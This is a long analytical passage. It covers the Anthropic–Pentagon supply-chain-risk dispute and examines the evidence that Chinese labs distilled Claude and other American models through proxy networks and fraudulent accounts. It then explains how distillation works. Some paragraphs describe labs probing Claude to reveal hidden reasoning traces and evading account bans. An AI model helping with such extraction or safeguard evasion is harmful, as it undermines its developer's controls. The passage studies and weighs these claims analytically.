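A dispute in the United States tested the other meanings of "democratic" more severely. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still forbade them to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the appeals court's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

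The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that they did so in social media posts that cited no legal authority. The formal designation followed in March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as the first applied to an American company. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

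Each side could claim to be defending democracy. The Pentagon's wording would leave the limits on military AI to laws passed by elected politicians, whereas Anthropic's would let a private company set two of those limits. A voter might well prefer the Pentagon's wording, but existing law permits things that many people would regard as an abuse of rights, such as the bulk purchases of personal data that Amodei wants to stop. AI could make it much easier to follow individuals through that data. The Pentagon's demand shows that it did not want a contract to rule out mass surveillance, but does not prove that it planned any.

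The government could easily have kept control of its own policy by buying from another company, as Anthropic argued in court. Instead, it punished Anthropic for its terms of sale by calling the company a security risk, and the courts have had to judge that step.

The courts have disagreed. The Pentagon had issued two designations under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief, so the company had to challenge them in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. National security, she wrote, is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noticed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the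 designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the judges had accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Many software suppliers can change their products after a sale, so the reasoning could apply to them too.

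On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, since it has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

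### The models withdrawn in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

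Someone who wants elected governments to control AI might welcome this, and Amodei himself has proposed letting federal officials block dangerous releases. But citizens can't hold officials accountable without knowing what rules they apply and whether they apply them equally. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which leaves the public little means of judging how the government uses its control over AI companies.

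### What the public wants

American AI is least democratic in the last sense, a public say in what companies build. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll for the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The institute is an advocacy group, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. The leading companies are still trying to build more capable systems.

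People often tell pollsters that they want caution on AI without making it a priority when they vote. Elections are still a way for the public to influence AI, and the companies know it. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Such spending is lawful and ordinary in American politics, but it means that talk of a race with China helps determine how much say voters have over AI.

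### Courts, elections and a free press

Defenders of "democratic AI" can answer that these failures are public because America is a democracy. Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon and sued the government, winning in one court and losing in another over a dissent. Journalists reported each step, and The Intercept can attack OpenAI in print while suing it. American voters can replace an administration that abuses AI, whereas Chinese citizens cannot vote out the Communist Party. Even Alibaba used an American court to challenge the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

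This is the best reason to treat the two systems differently, and Hendrix's commercial criticism does not refute it, because a company can profit from a distinction that is real. But the argument depends on how well the institutions work, and in this case they have worked slowly. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation before it ruled (SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026)). Two of its three judges, both appointed by Trump, asked at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If the full court leaves their ruling in place, other companies will have good reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers.

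American institutions also mainly protect people in the United States. Someone in Abu Dhabi whose government misuses an American model can't vote in an American election and would probably struggle to bring a case in an American court. For that person, the contract between OpenAI and the Emirati partner matters more than the country where the model was made.

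## What the accusers' records show, and what outsiders can check

Anyone can read the court rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon. Checking whether Chinese labs copied American models is much harder, because the proof would be in the American companies' usage records and the Chinese labs' training data, which neither side has made public. Outsiders have to rely on what the accusers choose to report and on Chinese papers that describe training on American models' answers.

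Nearly all the public counts come from Anthropic, which sells the model it says the labs copied. In February, the company cited the copying as a reason to keep export controls on chips.

### Google and Anthropic in February 2026

Google published its findings on 12 February, the day OpenAI wrote to the House committee. The main example in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The sender wanted Gemini to show its full reasoning traces, which Google normally replaces with summaries. Because the prompts covered many kinds of task, Google thinks the sender hoped to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces, in which case the sender got much less than the number of prompts suggests.

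Google did not name a lab or a country in this case. It blamed such attempts on researchers and private companies around the world. Moolenaar told the House committee in April that Google had verified Chinese copying, but that claim can't have come from Google's report. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) cautions that Google was assessing threats to its own products and cast itself as both "the victim and the hero".

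Anthropic named three Chinese labs eleven days later. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about one percent. Anthropic did not say when any of the campaigns began or ended.

Anthropic's February account is most detailed on MiniMax. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and later found that the timing of the requests matched MiniMax's public product plans. It also says that when it released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A lab collecting the best answers it could get might switch that fast, but so might a company whose programmers wanted the best coding assistant. The match with MiniMax's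 product plans is therefore better evidence of copying.

### Alibaba and the September report

Anthropic made its next accusation in a letter dated 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI. The public knows about the letter because journalists saw copies. According to Reuters, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges by operators affiliated with Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The requests concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out multi-step tasks), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

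Anthropic made the third and largest disclosure in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It said the labs got around its restrictions mainly through proxy services and accounts opened under false identities.

The table lists every count in the three disclosures, with Google's case for comparison.

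| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Capability sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed (Google) | Not given | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| DeepSeek | Not given; disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 for three labs | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Not given; disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, within the same 24,000 | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
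| MiniMax | Not given; disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the same 24,000 | Agentic coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network | Reasoning traces |
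| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Reasoning traces, grading and cleaning of data, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Coding sessions, grading of answers |

Anthropic gave no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax in September, because it accused them of getting Claude's answers in a different way. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It says MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's.

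Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the service to harvest conversations. That is plausible, but a company could also resell access to Claude in China just to make money. Outsiders cannot check who owns the company, because Anthropic did not name it.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' output. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, some of them from state users. Xiaomi allegedly answered its customers with its own model, stored the conversations and later ran them through Claude to produce training data.

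### Why the counts cannot be added up

The September figures cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, so their total of about 190 million exchanges has little meaning. DeepSeek appears to have collected about half as much as Moonshot, but in only 14 days. Its daily average was about 860,000 exchanges, compared with about 1.6 million for Alibaba, 250,000 for Moonshot, 200,000 for Zhipu and 20,000 for Xiaomi. Anthropic does not explain why it chose that two-week period for DeepSeek. It may have been the busiest part of a longer campaign, or the only part that Anthropic could measure well.

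The two Alibaba counts overlap, because 36 of the 45 days covered by the June letter fall within the September report's May-to-July period. The combined total is between 151 million and 180 million exchanges, depending on how many of the letter's 28.8 million took place in April.

If both of Anthropic's counts are complete, Alibaba sent at least 122 million requests in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Either the daily rate more than tripled after Anthropic found the campaign, which would reflect badly on the company's defences, or Anthropic's first count missed earlier traffic that it later discovered. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another, which fits the first explanation.

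The account numbers are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic counted almost 25,000 for Alibaba in June. In September it described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size, with more than 3,500 accounts active on the busiest day. These figures may all be right, since a lab that keeps losing accounts will use many more over several weeks than on any one day. But without each account's opening and closing dates, a reader can't tell whether the June and September figures describe the same accounts.

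The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of quantity, because one exchange might be a single grade out of ten and another several pages of computer code. One instruction to a coding assistant can also produce dozens of exchanges, because the software sends the model a new request after each step. On Alibaba's busiest day, each account sent about 850 requests on average. Few people could type that many, but a handful of programmers using such software on a shared account could send that many without collecting any training data.

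### Why an exchange observed is not an exchange used in training

Some of the requests in Anthropic's examples could not have helped train a student model. One lab sent over 12,000 requests to test different ways of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning, and Claude rejected the vast majority. Even a successful request may return less than the lab wanted, because Anthropic, like Google, shows most users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

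Labs also use Claude to prepare data. Anthropic attributes more than three million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says most of them were used to clean answers Zhipu had already collected. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one part of that process. If Zhipu collected an answer from Claude and then sent it back for cleaning, that one piece of training data would account for at least two exchanges.

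Other requests had little to do with distillation in the sense of training a model on another model's answers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's staff used Claude to develop the company's internal software and to research the design of its models. Programmers worldwide use Claude for similar work. Anthropic labels the 151 million exchanges it counted as distillation but does not explain whether it excluded this ordinary engineering work from the count.

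It is also unclear why Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude. It may have wanted to give them better answers, cope with a shortage of computing power, or gather training data. Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Anthropic gives the rate of forwarding for only one ten-day period. At that rate, three months of forwarding would account for fewer than three million of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges, so forwarding probably does not explain most of the total.

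The counts could also be too low, because they leave out traffic that Anthropic did not detect and transcripts that SenseTime bought, which other people had generated. One answer can also become several training examples. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers got about two from each of o1's answers by using them in two languages. An answer's usefulness depends on what the student model lacks, since the benefits of distillation are "very jagged", as Interconnects puts it.

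Some of Anthropic's claims go beyond counting exchanges. It says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in three generations of its models, Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic would need information from inside Alibaba to know this. It may have some, because engineers who ask Claude for help with training software have to show it the software. Anthropic also says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. One request of this kind would be much better evidence than another million exchanges, but Anthropic has not published any.

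### How Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs

An accuser has to show that the same people controlled a group of accounts, that those people worked for a particular lab, and that they wanted the answers for training. The three claims rest on different kinds of evidence, which vary in strength.

The first claim is the easiest to support. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent their requests in coordinated bursts. Unrelated customers would be unlikely to do this. But the operator of a proxy service also controls thousands of accounts at once, and its customers may be unrelated.

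Lawfare describes a grey market whose customers include university professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Some Chinese users pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Heavy traffic from a Chinese proxy service is therefore not by itself evidence of distillation. Anthropic acknowledged in February that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September it found that some of the accounts it associated with Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic assigned traffic by account, it could have counted one lab's requests as another's.

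Anthropic identified the labs by comparing internet addresses and the technical information attached to each request. It says this information led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. In some cases, other companies saw the same people on their systems. Evidence about named individuals is much stronger than a shared address, because a student or reseller would have no reason to leave traces of a senior Moonshot employee. It doesn't show whether the employee was acting for the lab, although a person working alone would hardly need millions of answers.

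Anthropic infers the purpose of the prompts from their repetition. In February it published an approximation of one typical prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of businesses might write something similar, but the company says it received tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. That would be persuasive evidence, but readers can see only the one harmless example and cannot check the rest.

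In its September report, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of two mobile applications for a Chinese network of fake dating apps, so that security researchers could look them up. It published no such list for any of the seven labs, so outsiders cannot investigate the claims about Alibaba in the same way. Anthropic has a good reason to be careful, since details of how it recognises distillation would help labs avoid detection.

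Nobody else can check Anthropic's particularly important claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover Claude's complete hidden reasoning. Lawyers at LawAI, who wrote before the September report, had seen "no evidence" that distillers could do this. They thought such access would change the legal case, because copiers would be getting something that ordinary customers cannot.

The American companies have not sued, so no court has tested this evidence. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) cites a Chinese specialist in intellectual property who said the companies preferred lobbying because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. In a lawsuit, an accused lab could demand to see the records and question the people who analysed them, but it would also risk having to hand over its own training data.

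The details make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the whole account or mistook ordinary customers for seven different labs. People working for several of those labs probably did collect Claude's answers on a large scale, against Anthropic's terms. The exact totals are less certain, and the claims about what the labs did with the answers are the least certain.

### The American agencies' advisory

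On 8 September the US government backed these accusations in a joint advisory, AA26-251A. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under the name Z.AI) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September list includes all of these companies except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies do not accuse.

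The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They base it on the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale alone doesn't show how much a lab depended on distillation. A lab could collect a hundred million answers and still owe most of its progress to its own research. To support their claim, the agencies would need to know what share of the training data came from American models and how much worse the Chinese models would have been without that data.

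The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this means awareness, not direction. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. The claim is modest, since American companies had been complaining publicly about distillation for more than a year and Chinese officials could hardly have missed the complaints.

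The advisory also lists the American models that each lab distilled, and these lists are easy to check against release dates. The agencies name twelve models as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and say the collection took place between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

| When the American company released it | Models on the agencies' DeepSeek list |
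|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear, because OpenAI sold no model under exactly this name | GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano |

At least eight of the twelve models had not been publicly released when DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train the original R1. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period when the agencies say the collection took place.

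Some of this could have an innocent explanation. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May under the same names, and Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews could have contributed to the May version. DeepSeek also used the V3 name for later models, including V3.2 in December 2025, which could have drawn on every model in the list. The agencies may have listed all the models that DeepSeek used over a year or more and linked them to its two most famous products. That would be careless, but the underlying records could still be accurate.

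The mistake matters because R1 is the model that shook the stock market and made people doubt the export controls. The list leaves only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller related model as models R1 could have learned from. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model whose results R1 matched, is not on the list, although OpenAI had released a preview of it in September 2024. The list is therefore consistent with DeepSeek's statement to the referees at *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

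The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. They do not estimate that cost, and SecureWorld notes that they offer no independent accounts.

The agencies' claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. They say it used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2 in late 2025. But MiniMax released M2 in October, and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November, so the claim can be true only of a later version in the M2 series.

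CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on the agencies' list for Moonshot. The real number is smaller, because the agencies list both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, which is its popular name. They also include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers without an account or anyone's permission, so it does not belong in a list of unauthorised extraction.

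The agencies' most specific claim about Moonshot is that it extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. The release dates make this possible but leave little time for it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to The New Guard's *The Off Switch Found Hands*, withdrew it three days later and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. Moonshot employee Randy Xia counted the available time from 1 July. Including the June release adds a few days, but the total is still only enough for late fine-tuning.

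Anthropic is the company best placed to confirm the White House's accusation against Moonshot, but its published account gives the accusation little support. In September it wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and it did not name the lab. The only lab it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. In Moonshot's case it mentions Opus, an older line of Claude models. The agencies may have other evidence, or Moonshot may have bought transcripts from a reseller.

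Some of the advisory's information seems to come from the companies. SecureWorld's summary of it includes two details that Anthropic had reported in February: MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and the proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. Agencies with access to foreign intelligence may well have confirmed such details independently, but they do not say which ones. Until they do, readers can't assume that the advisory and Anthropic's disclosures are independent sources for the same event.

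### Papers by Chinese researchers

Chinese researchers have provided another kind of evidence by describing their own work. For the review published in November 2026, Reuters read more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These included the Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper with 10,750 training examples.

Researchers at Alibaba published another such paper in April 2025. According to AsiaOne, they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. In February 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for several AI agents working on the same programming problem, then training a smaller model on those plans to coordinate such agents. Reuters also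 found companies that sell software to automate the process, and specialists who prepare the data.

Anthropic can see the requests but not the training. These papers report both and identify the teacher and student models. The Chinese researchers also had no interest in helping an American company make its case. The Alibaba paper is the most telling, because it comes from one of the accused labs and concerns the Qwen family. It is the clearest public evidence that Alibaba has trained models on the output of American ones.

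These documents have limits too. The three projects used OpenAI's models, not Claude, and trained research models or smaller Qwen models, not the companies' best products. The largest number Reuters gives, 10,750 examples, is tiny compared with 151 million exchanges. A paper may also describe work that OpenAI's terms permit. The 300 documents include government policies and job advertisements that may not mention an American model, so the total is not a count of copying cases.

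In August, Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) drew on more than 80 papers and patents and made a similar finding about military research. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* uses the same kind of evidence. Together, the papers make it very hard to deny that Chinese institutions distil American models, but they do not prove that Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek ran the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

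Interviews also support this. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* draws on meetings with lab researchers who had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor, which would give a lab a practical reason to take data from an American model instead. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cited people with direct knowledge who said Chinese developers were rushing to distil Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models harder to copy. If this is right, a fall in Anthropic's counts would not show that copying had declined. Google has published nothing comparable to Anthropic's counts by lab, so the shift would barely appear in the public record.

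### What disclosure would let outsiders check

Anthropic could report figures for every lab over the same months, remove overlaps, and separate requests that Claude refused from those it answered. It could also count ordinary programming help separately and publish the total number of exchanges with Claude in the same period. None of this would require revealing how it detects distillation. The agencies could correct their lists by stating which version of R1, V3 or M2 each American model allegedly helped to train.

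Someone outside Anthropic would have to examine its records to test the attribution. The company could let an independent auditor draw a random sample of the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, check the evidence for each, and publish the share that seem to come from the lab. An auditor chosen jointly with a university or a foreign government would convince more people than an American agency. OpenAI and Google could help by publishing their own counts by lab and identifying the cases where they saw the same people as Anthropic.

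The claim about forwarded requests is unusually easy to test because customers have their own records. A business that sent DeepSeek or Moonshot a question in July could compare its time and content with Anthropic's copy. A match would show that Anthropic received a request the customer had sent to another company. Anthropic says the forwarded and replayed data included names and email addresses, so it could contact some of the people affected and ask them to confirm this publicly.

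Only the Chinese labs can settle how much of the material they used. An auditor could search a lab's training data for a sample of the answers Claude gave to suspected accounts, without showing either company the other's records. A search that found nothing would give DeepSeek or Moonshot a strong defence, though not a perfect one, because a lab could hand over incomplete data or rewrite the answers before training.

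American companies can also look for traces of copying without the Chinese labs' cooperation. A company could give suspected accounts a few distinctive but harmless answers that appear nowhere else, and check whether a newly released Chinese model reproduces them unusually often. Since many of these models are open-weight, other researchers could repeat the test. The company would have to deposit the answers with a third party before the model's release, to prove that it hadn't picked them afterwards. A positive result would show that the answers had reached the training data, though the lab might have bought them from a reseller instead of collecting them itself.

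## What a model can learn from another model's answers

Finding thousands of Claude's answers in a Chinese lab's training data would not show how much they had improved the lab's model. People who argue that Chinese labs depend on American models assume that a model can learn a large part of another model's ability from its answers. Experiments show that it can learn a good deal, but how much depends on the kind of answer, the model being trained and what the developer does next.

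### The original method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described Google's original form of distillation for models that sort inputs into classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 to 9. A model of this kind gives each class a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*qᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

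Here *zᵢ* is the logit for class *i*, *qᵢ* is its probability, and *T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose a large model is given an image of a handwritten 2 and assigns a logit of 10 to "2", 4 to "3" and 1 to "7". If we ignore the other digits, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 99.74, 0.25 and 0.01 percent. At temperature 5 they are 68, 21 and 11 percent.

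An ordinary label records only that the image is a 2, while the teacher's probabilities also show that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The student therefore gets information about how the teacher generalises. At temperature 1 the small probabilities are too close to zero to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both models.

The student then learns by reducing a loss with two parts:

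*L* = *w* · *T*² · (−Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*) + (1 − *w*) · (−log *q*꜀)

In the first part, *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for class *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's, both at the high temperature. This part is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. In the second part, *q*꜀ is the student's probability for the correct class at temperature 1. The weight *w* sets the balance between the two parts, and the best results generally came with most of the weight on the first. The factor *T*² keeps the first part from losing influence as the temperature rises.

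On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6 percent of those in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

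### What text leaves out

A language model does something similar at every step, giving a probability to each token in its vocabulary before choosing one. A developer who has the teacher's weights can read all these probabilities, but an API customer normally gets only the chosen token. Lambert writes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026) that the technical form of distillation is therefore impossible with commercial API models, which leaves only training on their text.

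Text carries some information about the probabilities, because the teacher usually picks each token at random in proportion to them. A developer who asked the same question a thousand times could estimate the probabilities for the first token by counting. But the answers soon diverge, so most later tokens follow a sequence that occurs only once, and a single choice reveals little about the alternatives.

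*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) compared training a student on a teacher's text with a method that uses the teacher's probabilities. Most of the team work at Xiaomi, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, but this comparison used teachers the team had trained itself. The team used reinforcement learning to turn copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model into three specialists, in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. Then they tried to combine the specialists' abilities in one student.

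When the student trained on text that the specialists had written, it closed 82 percent of the gap between its own scores and theirs, averaged over the three subjects. In the other method the student wrote its own answers, and the matching specialist supplied its probabilities for the tokens at each position. Training then reduced this quantity:

Σᵥ *s*(*v*) log [*s*(*v*) ÷ *t*(*v*)]

Here *s*(*v*) and *t*(*v*) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token *v*. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows when the student gives a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher. This method closed 94 percent of the gap. The difference between using text and using probabilities was largest in software engineering, where text closed 65 percent of the gap and probabilities closed 95 percent.

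The probabilities may not explain the whole difference, because the second method also trained the student on its own answers. A student trained only on a teacher's writing gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Training on text still transferred most of the ability in this experiment, but the conditions were favourable because the teachers had started as copies of the student.

A model that is better at a subject can be a worse teacher of it. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with an outside model, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that was much better at mathematics, and trained the student on its probabilities. The student then scored 52 percent on the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 54 percent before this training and 65 percent with the original specialist. In another version of the training, the student's score fell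 below 1 percent. The team did not try training on the larger model's text, which might have worked better.

Several Chinese labs now use the method based on probabilities, which its developers call multi-teacher on-policy distillation. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models trained with it, along with Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2. According to *UI-MOPD* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers and learned from their probabilities for the entire vocabulary. A lab can do this only with teachers it runs itself, so "distillation" in a Chinese technical report may mean learning from the lab's own models. The word alone is not an admission of copying Claude or GPT.

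### The first imitations of ChatGPT

Early attempts to train models on a commercial model's text disappointed the people who studied them closely. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gathered ChatGPT's answers from public websites and fine-tuned older models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data. About 70 paid raters then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and judged about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

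On automatic tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitations did no better than the models they had started from, and training them on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help. The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and the raters had missed many of their factual errors.

Imitation could still teach a narrow skill. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers like those in one factual test, its score on that test rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. Broad imitation, however, seemed to need either an enormous dataset or a better starting model.

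Since then developers have gained better starting models and better material to copy. Models such as DeepSeek's R1 showed their reasoning traces, so a student could learn both the answer and how the teacher reached it. Newer base models were also pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which gave fine-tuning more to build on. Fine-tuning datasets grew too. DeepSeek's set for R1 held about 4.3 billion tokens, almost thirty times as many as the largest set in the 2023 study.

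### Copying the working

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison between copying a teacher and learning without one. They fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1. They trained another copy without a teacher's examples, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems.

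| Test | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | Trained on the examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The copy with a teacher scored higher than the copy without one on every test, with the largest margins in competition mathematics and programming. The researchers expected that reinforcement learning, which it had not received, would have improved it further. This is strong evidence that one model can learn to reason much better from another's written working. Learning this way also takes less computing, provided that somebody else has paid to train the teacher.

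The result is weaker evidence about a lab whose own model is already very large. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning alone to make an experimental model called R1-Zero. Its score on the same AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, higher than the smaller model reached by copying. Guo and colleagues concluded that distilling a strong model into a smaller one is economical and effective, but that surpassing human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

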